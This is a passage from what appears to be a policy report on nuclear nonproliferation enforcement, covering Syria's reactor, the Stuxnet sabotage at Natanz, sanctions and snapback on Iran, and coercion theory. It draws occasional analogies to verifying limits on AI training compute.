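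No rule clearly obliged the United States or Israel to share what they knew. *Uncovering Syria's Covert Reactor* (Schulte, 2010) points out that the IAEA's statute calls for members to provide information that would be helpful "in the judgement of the member". Even Schulte, a former American envoy to the IAEA, concluded that governments needed to share more. A compute regime would probably depend on national intelligence in the same way. A government that found a hidden data centre would have to decide whether to tell the inspectors, and telling them would warn the owner.

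### Why Syria did not try again

The raid explains why Syria had no reactor in 2008. It does not explain why Syria, unlike Iraq, still had no new programme years later. The two countries can be compared on four conditions:

| Condition | Iraq after 1981 | Syria after 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign supplier | France never rebuilt the reactor | No sign that North Korea offered to rebuild |
| Home-grown expertise | Scientists had already studied enrichment | Little known beyond a small research reactor and the fuel plant |
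| Alternative routes | Magnets, centrifuges and reactor fuel usable in a bomb | No known enrichment; about a kilogram of highly enriched uranium |
| Ruler's later priorities | Saddam ordered a secret programme within three months | Assad's aims unclear, then civil war from 2011 |

The loss of a supplier alone can't explain the difference, because Iraq lost its supplier too and continued its programme. The loss may have hurt Syria more, since North Korea seems to have provided the design of the whole reactor. But North Korea went on selling Syria other military goods, and there is no public evidence that it refused to help again.

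The civil war may explain why Assad did not rebuild the reactor from 2011 onwards, when he was fighting for survival and had little money or attention to spare. It does not explain the previous three and a half years, and Saddam had needed only three months. During those years Assad held indirect peace talks with Israel, and he knew that foreign intelligence services had seen inside his most secret building. Either might have discouraged him. The silence after the strike might also have made him less inclined to rebuild, because it spared him the public humiliation that Saddam suffered. These explanations are only plausible, and Schulte notes that Syria specialists who met in Washington in December 2009 were still puzzled by his motives.

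A lack of expertise and alternative routes fits the timing better, because Syria lacked both from the first day after the strike. Iraq could switch to enrichment, which its scientists could pursue in ordinary-looking buildings. Syria's uranium was useful only in a reactor, and another reactor would have meant another large building with a cooling system, at a time when Israeli and American analysts knew what to look for. The discovery of the fuel slightly weakens the point about expertise, since somebody in Syria could make reactor fuel by the tonne, perhaps with North Korean help. But it strengthens the point about routes, because Assad's government kept 55 tonnes of finished fuel behind walls for the rest of its time in power and apparently never found another way to use it.

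## Stuxnet: sabotage of a plant under inspection

Inspectors had never seen the Syrian reactor, but they were regularly visiting Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz when the Stuxnet worm damaged its centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. They had cameras at the doors, and every three months the IAEA reported how many centrifuges Iran had installed and how much uranium it had enriched. These figures are the best public evidence of how much the sabotage achieved.

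### Who was behind it

Computer security companies discovered Stuxnet in the summer of 2010. Two years later David Sanger of the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had created it, in an operation code-named Olympic Games that began under President George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama. The American law professor Fidler (2012) wrote that the report confirmed what many had suspected. Neither government has acknowledged a role.

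Aanonsen (2025) warns in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* that the public record is thin and selective. Much of it depends on what American officials chose to tell reporters. In their account, Bush disliked both of his options, which were to support an Israeli air strike or to keep negotiating. Negotiations might fail, and they would not reassure Israel in the meantime. He asked for a third option, and his military proposed a cyber operation. If this is right, Stuxnet was meant to slow Iran down and to persuade Israel to wait.

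### What the inspectors counted

The centrifuges at Natanz worked in linked groups of 164, called cascades. The clearest signs of trouble were in the plant's second unit, where 12 of the 18 cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009 but only 6 were by November. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected machines in 11 of the 18. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines around that time, presumably because they had broken. Diplomats who had seen the IAEA's files gave a similar figure, 900 to 1,000, to the Washington Post's Joby Warrick, in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*. Inspectors had looked at each of the removed machines after it left the building.

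Stuxnet probably did not break all of them. This type of centrifuge is unreliable, and officials close to the IAEA said up to 10 percent could fail in a year. At that rate a plant with 8,700 machines would lose about 435 in six months without sabotage, which leaves perhaps 500 to explain. The inspectors could not tell why the machines had failed. Iran told them it was refurbishing centrifuges that had stood idle for months. A batch of badly made parts is another possibility, though Albright and colleagues point out that it would not explain why the machines lasted as long as they did. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", so some damage is hard to dispute.

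The table shows what happened to the plant as a whole. Its first figures come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), the last quarterly report before the large loss of machines. The later figures come from the IAEA's reports of February 2010, November 2010 (reprinted in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council*, 2010) and August 2013, except for the number of machines enriching in 2013, which is from the Bipartisan Policy Center.

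| Date | Centrifuges installed | Centrifuges enriching | Enriched uranium gas produced since 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 1,763 kg |
| Late January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | 2,065 kg |
| Early November 2010 | 8,426 | up to 4,816 | 3,183 kg |
| August 2013 | 16,424 | 9,156 | 9,704 kg |

The number of installed machines fell by only 266 in the year after November 2009, because Iran replaced most of what it removed. Nobody could have known from these totals alone that Iran had taken about a thousand machines out of the plant.

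Output rose throughout. The inspectors' yearly stocktakings show that Iran produced about 79 kilograms of enriched gas a month between November 2008 and November 2009, and about 121 kilograms a month over the next eleven months, when most of the replacements took place. The monthly average rose to 176 kilograms over the following two years and, by Iran's own estimate, to 231 kilograms from October 2012 to August 2013.

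The plant could produce more after losing over a tenth of its machines because it had not been using most of them. In November 2009 over half of the installed centrifuges were not enriching uranium, and in the damaged unit 12 cascades were standing by without any. Most of the machines that Iran removed seem to have come from those 12, so Iran lost spare capacity more than output. One diplomat told Warrick that the plant's managers were also determined that the IAEA's reports would show no drop in production.

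Enrichment did stop once. On 16 November 2010 no cascades were enriching, and six days later Iran said that 28 were running again. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked whether Stuxnet was responsible. It may have been, or Iran may have shut the plant down to clean its computers. Iran gave the inspectors no reason for the stoppage.

### How long a delay?

In February 2011 Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, called the effect "significant", according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). They thought Stuxnet had helped to slow the plant's expansion but had not delayed the growth of the uranium stockpile. In January Albright and Stricker had argued in *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* that Iran's various troubles, including shortages of parts, would give diplomacy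 more time and make military strikes less imminent. Also in January, Meir Dagan, who had just retired as head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, said that Iran could not build a bomb before 2015, though he soon qualified this.

In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) disagreed. She found the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and argued that the attack was neither very effective nor well timed and might even have helped Iran. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Lindsay (2013) concluded that such attacks add only marginally to the power of already strong states. He wrote, as quoted by the Cato Institute, that Stuxnet at best caused "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate".

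Much of this dispute is about what to compare the plant with. Barzashka compared the plant after the attack with the plant before it, and found it had grown. Albright and his colleagues compared it with the plant Iran might otherwise have had. The number of working cascades gives Albright's side some support. Iran had 30 cascades enriching in June 2009 if the first unit was running in full, as it was that November. It had 24 in November 2009 and 23 in January 2010, and got back to 29 only in November 2010. By November 2012 it had 54, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran continues with enrichment program*. So the plant's growth stalled for about a year and a half, while the stockpile grew without interruption. Stuxnet may have caused all of that stall or only part of it, because the decline began months before the big loss of machines and nobody has established publicly when the worm first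 did damage.

Iran was able to replace its broken centrifuges, despite hopes that each would be a permanent loss. Albright and Stricker had estimated that, unless Iran could buy more materials abroad, it had enough for 12,000 to 15,000 first-generation centrifuges in all, including some 2,000 that had already broken. By August 2013 it had more than 18,000 of them installed at Natanz and at Fordow, a second enrichment plant inside a mountain.

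Barzashka's suggestion that Iran gained from the attack is harder to support. She argues, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), that Stuxnet exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If Iran had used that knowledge to run its centrifuges better, each working machine should have produced more after 2010. But each made roughly 28 grams a month in 2010 and 25 grams in 2012–13. Total output grew because Iran ran more machines, and it had planned a much larger plant from the start. Iran very likely improved its computer security, but centrifuge counts can't show that.

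The attackers also spent money and took on risks for whatever delay they got. The Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. Albright warned that other countries could copy Stuxnet and use it against American power grids, and some of the scholars Aanonsen reviews believe that the attack led Iran to develop its own capacity for cyberattacks.

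### Why a secret attack makes a poor threat

Sabotage delays a programme by breaking things, whether or not the victim knows who did it. Coercing a government is harder, because the government has to understand what the attacker wants, expect more damage if it refuses, and believe that the damage will stop if it gives in.

The managers at Natanz apparently did not know at first that anyone was attacking them. In Sanger's account, as Aanonsen retells it, they blamed the failures on human error. If they believed their own staff had broken the machines, they had no reason to offer a foreign government anything.

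After the discovery, Iran could guess who was responsible and roughly what they wanted, since the Security Council had been demanding for years that it suspend enrichment. But it could not know what it would gain by complying. A government that denies an attack can't promise to end it, and Iran's leaders might well have suspected that the attackers would carry on anyway or wanted to bring down the regime. Malware was also hard to use as a threat. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters, Lindsay argues that most cyber weapons are useless for making threats because they depend on secrecy. An attacker who reveals enough to be believed also shows the victim what to repair. The need for secrecy also limited the damage, because the attackers had to hold back to avoid discovery.

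Albright told Warrick that the discovery of Stuxnet had hurt the Iranians' confidence and would make them feel more vulnerable. Feeling vulnerable could make a government more willing to bargain, but it could equally make it hide or protect its plants. Iran told the IAEA in 2009 that it was building Fordow because of threats to bomb Natanz. This explanation suited Iran, which had kept the site secret, and other governments said that design work had begun in 2006, earlier than Iran admitted. On either date, Fordow was not a response to Stuxnet. Lindsay also found that states are most attracted to cyberattacks when fear of retaliation rules out anything stronger. A victim who reasons the same way may take sabotage as a sign that the attacker does not want a war.

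The timing of the negotiations gives little support to the idea that Stuxnet coerced Iran. Iran agreed to freeze parts of its programme in November 2013, more than three years after the worm was discovered. By then Iran had almost twice as many centrifuges as before the attack and was under heavy sanctions. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, a 2015 commentary in the Christian Science Monitor, argues that the worm pushed neither side to negotiate, but accepts that it probably helped to delay enrichment until diplomats could reach a deal. As for the second purpose, Israel did not bomb Natanz in those years, but whether Stuxnet persuaded it to wait is conjecture, because the United States was also urging restraint in other ways.

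Later sabotage at Natanz was just as ambiguous. A fire and explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new plant for assembling centrifuges, and in April 2021 an explosion and a blackout hit the site. Officials and news reports disagreed about the cause of the second incident and the extent of the damage, according to The Intercept (2021). Iran and the United States had just begun indirect talks on reviving the 2015 deal, and Iranian officials could not tell whether the saboteurs wanted a stricter deal or none. Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet. Proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage would run into the same difficulty, because the threat has to be public while the means of carrying it out have to stay secret.

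### Did sabotage cost the inspectors Iran's trust?

Iran had two possible reasons to blame the inspectors for Stuxnet. The inspectors might have passed on what they saw inside the plant, and their published counts let anyone follow the damage, including whoever had caused it. There is no public evidence that inspectors helped the attackers. Albright and colleagues concluded that anyone targeting Natanz would have needed details of its equipment that the IAEA did not have, because Iran had never let inspectors examine it closely. The attackers probably read the IAEA's reports, but this too is conjecture.

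Stuxnet did not visibly change how Iran treated inspectors. Iran had rejected 38 inspectors in January 2007, and a few others earlier, years before the worm was discovered. In August 2010, weeks after the discovery, it wrote to the IAEA to accept new inspectors. Three years later, all its declared enrichment was still under safeguards, and the IAEA concluded that Natanz had operated as Iran declared.

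In 2021, though, sabotage did reduce the inspectors' access. After an attack that June on a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj, Iran removed the IAEA's cameras and said it was investigating whether the attackers had hacked them. The IAEA rejected the idea but could not install new cameras until December. Iran may have believed its accusation, or it may have wanted a pretext, since it had already been cutting back the monitoring agreed under the 2015 deal. The inspectors lost continuity of knowledge at Karaj and could not say how many centrifuge parts Iran had made there while the cameras were gone.

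## Sanctions on Iran: pressure, bargain and collapse

Sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports by more than half by the time it agreed to freeze parts of its nuclear programme in November 2013, and supporters of sanctions often cite this as their best case. But Iran had installed centrifuges faster than ever in the year after the oil sanctions took hold, and the United States left the deal that followed less than three years after agreeing to it.

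### Deterring, raising costs and trading

A government may give up the idea of a bomb because it expects sanctions. If it goes ahead anyway, sanctions can make its programme slower and more expensive, and other governments can offer to lift them in exchange for limits. Using sanctions to deter conflicts with using them to bargain. Sanctions deter best when they look automatic and lasting, but no government will accept limits in exchange for relief unless it believes the other side can lift them.

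In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, the political scientist Nicholas Miller sets out three conditions for sanctions to deter a government from pursuing a nuclear programme. The government has to believe the threat, the harm from sanctions has to outweigh the programme's value to it, and it has to be able to avoid sanctions by holding back. Miller thinks people often forget the last condition. Any enforced limit needs the same assurance that those who comply will not be punished.

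### Miller's hidden successes

Miller's earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), explains why sanctions may work better than their record suggests. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and 15 of them depend heavily on American trade and protection. All 15 drop the idea because they expect to be punished. The other five go ahead, the United States imposes sanctions on them, and one stops. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives a success rate of one in five, although the policy has stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

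The numbers in that example are invented, but Miller thinks something similar has happened since the late 1970s. Until then, the United States had not consistently punished states that sought a bomb. Congress then passed laws that made sanctions nearly automatic. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) explains that a president who has reliable information about a violation must make a determination under these laws and cannot simply decline to apply them.

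Miller tested the argument on countries worldwide between 1950 and 2000, using case histories of South Korea and Taiwan and his own list of American nonproliferation sanctions. He measured dependence on the United States by trade, aid and the presence of American troops. Once the laws were in force, dependent states were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the states that still pursued them were mostly isolated ones with little to lose.

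Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, found that sanctions ended a programme already under way in only 3 of 22 cases. In a roundtable on the book by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Fuhrmann explains that the book's argument predicts a low figure, because a government that starts a programme has usually already taken the risk of sanctions into account. Once imposed, sanctions should therefore work mainly on governments that underestimated them. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before Congress acted and did not expect to be punished. Iran, at least for a time, seems to have faced broader sanctions than it had expected.

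Miller's reviewers mostly accept the argument but question how much of the decline in nuclear programmes it explains. Fuhrmann points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, a few years before the American laws. Miller controlled for treaty membership and the result held, but the treaty may also have changed the behaviour of states outside it. A statistical model can hardly separate the effects of a change in 1970 from those of one in 1976. Julia Macdonald adds that supplier states also began to restrict nuclear exports in the mid-1970s, so some governments may have given up because they couldn't buy the equipment. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

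A country that hosts American troops has less need of its own bomb, which also makes it hard to say how much of the restraint came from fear of sanctions. But the troops can't explain a change in the late 1970s if they were there all along. The sanctions were also less automatic than the laws suggest. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and made stopping Pakistan's nuclear programme a lower priority. Miller has probably found a real effect, but measuring its size requires estimating how many countries would have tried to build a bomb without the threat of sanctions.

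Countries that import all their AI chips would resemble Miller's dependent states, and the threat of losing supplies might keep them within a compute limit. The United States and China, which train the most capable models, are much less dependent on others.

### Sanctions, oil and centrifuges, 2006–2013

Iran was one of the hard cases because it had traded little with the United States since the 1979 revolution, so American sanctions could hurt it badly only if other countries joined in. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) lists four Security Council resolutions that imposed sanctions, passed in 2006, 2007, 2008 and 2010. They restricted nuclear and missile goods, arms, and the assets of named people and companies, but did not ban buying Iranian oil.

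The United States and the European Union targeted Iran's oil exports. A US law of December 2011 threatened foreign banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank, but exempted countries that substantially cut their purchases. Sanctions that punish foreigners for dealing with the target are called secondary sanctions. The EU's ban on Iranian oil took full effect in July 2012. From February 2013, the United States also pressed the remaining buyers to hold their payments in accounts in their own countries, where Iran could spend the money on little except local goods.

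The table compares the sanctions with Iran's oil trade and its main enrichment plant at Natanz. The oil figures are approximate annual averages, in millions of barrels of crude a day.

| Date | Sanctions added | Oil output | Oil exports | Centrifuges installed | Enriched gas produced since 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2007 | First two UN rounds | 3.9 | 2.5 | about 3,000 | under 100 kg |
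| November 2010 | Two more UN rounds; US penalties on foreign banks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 8,426 | 3,183 kg |
| August 2013 | US limits on oil payments; EU oil embargo | 2.7 | 1.1 | 16,424 | 9,704 kg |

Until 2012 the sanctions and the nuclear programme grew together while oil exports held up. Governments added sanctions because Iran was adding centrifuges. That explains much of the parallel growth, so the pattern doesn't show that sanctions made the programme grow.

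The sanctions may still have slowed the programme. The Congressional Research Service credits them with "evident success" in doing so, but adds that Iran was getting better at making bomb material. Nobody can settle the matter, because there is no unsanctioned Iran for comparison. Shortages of imported materials hampered Iran but did not stop it from adding centrifuges.

The oil sanctions hurt much more. Iran's economy shrank by about 6 or 7 percent in the year after March 2012, and its currency lost more than half its value. Yet between August 2012 and August 2013 Iran installed about 7,000 more centrifuges at Natanz, its largest increase in any year. The figures fit two explanations: Iran's leaders may have been defying the pressure, or adding centrifuges they could later trade away.

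In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on getting sanctions lifted, and five months later his government accepted the freeze. This is the best evidence that economic pressure changed Iranian policy. But the United States had also changed its policy, from insisting that Iran stop enriching altogether to signalling that it could accept a limited programme. The two countries had begun secret talks in Oman in 2012, before Rouhani's election.

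Within about two years, Iran lost most of its oil income, got a new president and received a better offer. Any one of these alone might not have been enough. Sanctions probably gave Iran a strong reason to bargain, but we can't tell from the figures whether it would have accepted a demand to stop enriching. The number of centrifuges at Natanz then stayed almost unchanged until the final deal in July 2015, even though oil exports did not recover. The prospect of relief, and perhaps fear of further sanctions, was enough to keep the freeze in place.

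### Limits for relief, and the American exit

In the 2015 deal, Iran accepted the caps on enrichment and the closer inspection, and also agreed to remove the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium. Iran had to do most of the physical work before getting sanctions relief. It took out roughly 13,000 centrifuges and sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia.

In return, on 16 January 2016, the Security Council ended the provisions of its earlier resolutions, and the EU and the United States lifted or suspended their nuclear sanctions. The United States kept most of its ban on American companies trading with Iran. Iran's oil exports rose back above two million barrels a day within the year.

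Iran would have needed months to reinstall its centrifuges and years to rebuild its stockpile, but an American president could end sanctions relief with a signature. President Trump did so on 8 May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal. He considered its terms too weak and too short-lived, and objected that they did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

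The other parties stayed in the deal but could not replace what Iran had lost. European companies had to choose between the Iranian market and the American one, and most left Iran. European governments set up a payments channel to get around American sanctions, but it did not complete its first transaction until March 2020. By late 2019 Iran was exporting less than half a million barrels of oil a day, less than in 2013.

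Iran kept to the limits for about 14 months after the American exit. The IAEA verified in July 2019 that Iran had begun to exceed them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Iran argued that paragraph 36 of the deal let it reduce its commitments because the other parties had not delivered the promised benefits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and that April it began enriching to 60 percent.

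By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). If all of it was at that level, it contained about

440.9 × 0.6 ≈ 265 kilograms of uranium-235,

or more than ten significant quantities. Under the deal Iran had been allowed a tenth of one.

### Too little pressure, or relief that did not last?

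Trump argued in 2018 that the deal had lifted sanctions just when American leverage was greatest. Iran's oil income had collapsed, and critics of the deal thought another year or two of pressure would have won permanent limits, or even an end to enrichment. They also pointed out that most of the deal's nuclear limits were due to expire, while Iran could immediately spend the money it received.

Waiting for a better deal in 2015 would have been risky, though the critics may be right that one was possible. Iran would have been free to add centrifuges, and it was then two to three months from having enough material for a bomb. The sanctions also relied on countries such as China, India and Japan buying less Iranian oil than they wanted. They might have stopped cooperating if they thought the United States had turned down a reasonable offer.

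Trump's own campaign came close to testing the critics' view. It cut Iran's oil exports below the 2013 level and kept them low for about two years, but Iran expanded its nuclear work instead of accepting stricter terms. Supporters of the campaign reply that it ended too soon, because President Joe Biden took office in January 2021 and Iran could wait for him. That is a fair point, but the earlier oil embargo had produced a freeze in only 16 months. The earlier pressure had wide support abroad and came with an offer that Iran could accept, while the later campaign had little foreign support and its public demands included an end to all enrichment.

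In the CNAS commentary, Miller draws the opposite lesson from the same events. He argues that the United States has repeatedly punished countries that limited their weapons programmes. Iraq dismantled its programmes after 1991 but remained under sanctions, and the United States invaded it in 2003. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003, and eight years later NATO's air campaign helped overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The United States also delayed the benefits it had promised North Korea in 1994. Miller counts the American exit from the Iran deal as the latest case.

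These cases differ. NATO intervened in Libya because of an uprising, not because of the nuclear bargain, and North Korea had secretly started to enrich uranium. But a government deciding whether to give up a weapons programme cares more about what happened to Gaddafi than about NATO's reasons.

Iran's later behaviour supports Miller only in part. When it negotiated over reviving the deal in 2021 and 2022, it demanded a guarantee that no future president would withdraw, and American officials said they could not bind a successor. But Iran kept negotiating, and it held several rounds of talks with the second Trump administration in the spring of 2025. The deal's collapse seems to have made Iran demand more in return for a new one and keep more of its programme as insurance.

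Miller suggests involving Congress more closely in future deals, so that the next president is less likely to undo them. Miller also suggests delivering sanctions relief faster, for instance through export credits that could help companies start trading. These measures would help, but Congress was deeply divided over Iran in 2015, and requiring its full support might have prevented a deal.

### How snapback reversed the veto

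The deal's Western negotiators had a different worry. If Iran cheated after the Security Council had lifted its sanctions, Russia or China could veto their return. The answer was snapback, which the Council wrote into Resolution 2231. The procedure has two stages, one under the deal and one at the Council, as Security Council Report (2025), a research group that follows the Council, explains:

1. A government in the deal that believes Iran is guilty of "significant non-performance" takes its complaint to the deal's joint commission, which has up to 35 days to settle it.
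2. If the dispute remains unsettled, the government may notify the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
3. The Council must vote within those 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted one within ten days, the Council's president has to do so.
4. Unless the Council adopts that resolution, the earlier sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

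A Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto. Imposing sanctions normally requires such a resolution, but under snapback, one was needed to keep sanctions lifted after a complaint. A permanent member that had made the complaint could therefore bring the sanctions back alone by vetoing that resolution. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, report that some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto".

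The procedure also required no independent ruling. The complaining government only had to believe that Iran had seriously broken its commitments, and it did not need a finding from the IAEA. This made the threat hard to block but gave Iran little protection against a complaint made in bad faith.

John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, warned that snapback set a precedent that others could use to get around an American veto. Sievers and Daws reply that the Council could create snapback only through a resolution that any permanent member could have vetoed. All five agreed in advance not to protect Iran, which had no veto of its own. The United States and China would have to give up much more under a similar clause in a compute treaty, because each would lose the power to block penalties against itself.

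### Two attempts to use it

The United States made the first attempt to trigger snapback in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal, when it told the Security Council that Iran was in breach. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that it had left only a non-binding political arrangement, and that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant with the right to trigger snapback. The remaining parties rejected this argument. UN Secretary-General António Guterres declined to act because of the uncertainty, and the Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

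The resolution's wording gave the American case some support, but few governments wanted to let a country abandon a deal and then use it to punish Iran. Snapback meant that no country could veto the return of sanctions, but governments could still refuse to accept that anyone had validly triggered it.

Britain, France and Germany made the second attempt at snapback on 28 August 2025, two months after the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Their right to use it would lapse on 18 October. They had offered to extend that deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but Iran's response did not satisfy them.

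On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations record shows 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions, so the resolution would have failed even if no member had a veto. A week later the Council rejected a proposal by Russia and China to extend the deadline by six months. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time, 30 days after the notification.

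The mechanism worked as designed, but by then little was left to protect. Iran had exceeded the limits for six years, and inspectors could no longer reach its enriched uranium. The threat to use the mechanism had given the Europeans leverage during those years, but it did not restore the limits, and they had less to offer Iran after they carried it out.

### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognise

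China, Iran and Russia told the Security Council in a letter on 18 October 2025 that the three European governments had no right to use snapback, because they had stopped keeping their own commitments and had not completed the deal's dispute procedure. The letter also said that Resolution 2231 had expired that day. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes the opposing view that the Europeans acted validly and all the earlier sanctions are in force again.

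The Russian and Chinese argument has some basis, since the Europeans had kept some missile sanctions that they were due to lift in 2023. But the Europeans said they kept them because of Iran's breaches, and they had opened the dispute procedure in January 2020. The resolution also required only that a participant give notice, and the Europeans had never left the deal, whereas the United States had already left by 2020. The Europeans have the better case, but no court is likely to rule on it.

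Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, so they have obstructed the bodies that would monitor them. Snapback revived a Council committee and a panel of independent experts, who were supposed to investigate violations. Guterres proposed members for the panel, but the Council had to approve them by consensus and never did, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). The dispute spread to unrelated business, and by August 2026 the Council had gone eight months without agreeing on who should chair its committees, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026).

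On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The governments that support the sanctions consider them still in force. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. According to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, the United States accuses Russia of breaching them by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. China buys most of Iran's oil, which the UN sanctions do not cover.

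The United States has since looked for a way around the veto. Massoud (2026) reported on 1 October, in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, that the US wanted a new multinational body to do the panel's work. The Associated Press had mentioned a possible model, the monitoring team that several governments set up after Russia ended the UN's North Korea panel in 2024. Such a team could publish evidence, but Russia and China would not be obliged to help it.

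The IAEA's Board had meanwhile referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). When the Council met on the referral in October, China criticised American policy and Russia denied that the meeting was lawful, according to the Iranian state broadcaster (Press TV, 2026, *China slams US policy on Iran*).

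## Why a threat of force can open a country to inspectors or close it

In November 2002 Iraq let UN weapons inspectors back in because the United States was preparing to invade. Four years earlier it had stopped cooperating with them, although its leaders expected the United States to bomb Iraq in response. The larger threat in 2002 explains part of the difference. But Libya expanded its secret nuclear programme after September 2001, when its leader thought an American attack had become more likely, and gave it up two years later. A government's response also depends on what it expects to happen if it complies.

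### When compliance pays

The American economist Thomas Schelling, who studied threats during the Cold War, argued that a threat works only if its target can avoid the pain by giving in. To the target, the pain has to "appear contingent on his behavior" (quoted in Pauly 2025, *The Art of Coercion*).

Suppose a state gains G by breaking a limit and loses L if another state attacks it. Violating is then worth G minus the expected loss from an attack. Complying brings no gain, and it may not remove the danger either. The state does better by complying when

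(chance of attack if it violates − chance of attack if it complies) × L > G.

The table works through three illustrations with invented numbers. In each of them L is 100 and G is 30.

| Illustration | Chance if it violates | Chance if it complies | Loss avoided by complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate threat, believable promise | 60% | 10% | 50 | Complies |
| Greater threat, weak promise | 70% | 50% | 20 | Violates |
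| Certain attack, weaker promise | 100% | 75% | 25 | Violates |

The state in the second row faces more danger than the state in the first but has less reason to comply. Even the certainty of an attack does not persuade the state in the third row to comply, because complying would probably not save it.

A more destructive threat can make up for a weak promise. If L in the second row were 200, complying would avoid a loss of 40, and the state would give in. So a government that fears invasion may comply for a slim chance of safety. But if complying makes no difference to the chance of attack, no threat is large enough to make the state comply. The same reasoning applies to sanctions, where L is the harm from remaining under them.

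### Why complying may not bring safety

A government strong enough to make a frightening threat is also strong enough to attack after it has got what it wanted. Massing troops or rallying a coalition makes the threat more believable, but it also weakens the government's promise not to attack if the other side complies. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. The Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) summarises his article, which examines the dilemma through the nuclear talks with Iran. His book also covers South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

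Pauly thinks that even a sincere government can find it hard to keep a promise not to punish a target that complies. It may go on punishing the target over other disputes. Schelling saw a similar problem with his children, who defied him if he was "mad already". The government's allies or legislature may also want more than it does. And a state that confesses may reveal something worse than anyone suspected, provoking the attack it hoped to avoid. Pauly suggests attaching a separate punishment to each demand, keeping potential spoilers out of the talks, and showing the target how much the other side already knows.

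According to studies he cites, American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. He also finds that US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain on average 13 times as many threats as assurances of this kind. Missing assurances may not be the cause of the low success rate, because threats, like the sanctions Miller studied, may be used mostly against stubborn governments.

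Inspections can make it more dangerous for a state to comply. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that might arm and a rival that wants to check on it. Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but what they see, such as the layout of a base or a dictator's security arrangements, may also help the rival attack. The rival therefore needs a minimum level of openness, but above some maximum level it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible.

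Inspection can increase a state's loss from an attack that comes after it has complied. Suppose the chance of attack is 60 percent if the state violates and 25 percent if it complies, an attack causes a loss of 100, and violating brings a gain of 30. Complying then reduces the expected loss by 60 − 25 = 35, slightly more than the gain from violating. But if the inspectors' knowledge would raise the loss from an attack after compliance to 130, complying reduces the expected loss by only 60 − 32.5 = 27.5, and the state keeps the inspectors out.

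Coe and Vaynman show that, in their model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed nothing of military value. However tempting it was to cheat, the state could keep opening up until cheating was hopeless. Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then decided that it could not accept them in its own factories. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor to detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A regime limiting training compute would need something similar, since a data centre can hold trade secrets and military work alongside the training run that inspectors want to check.

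### Inspections in Iraq, 1991–98

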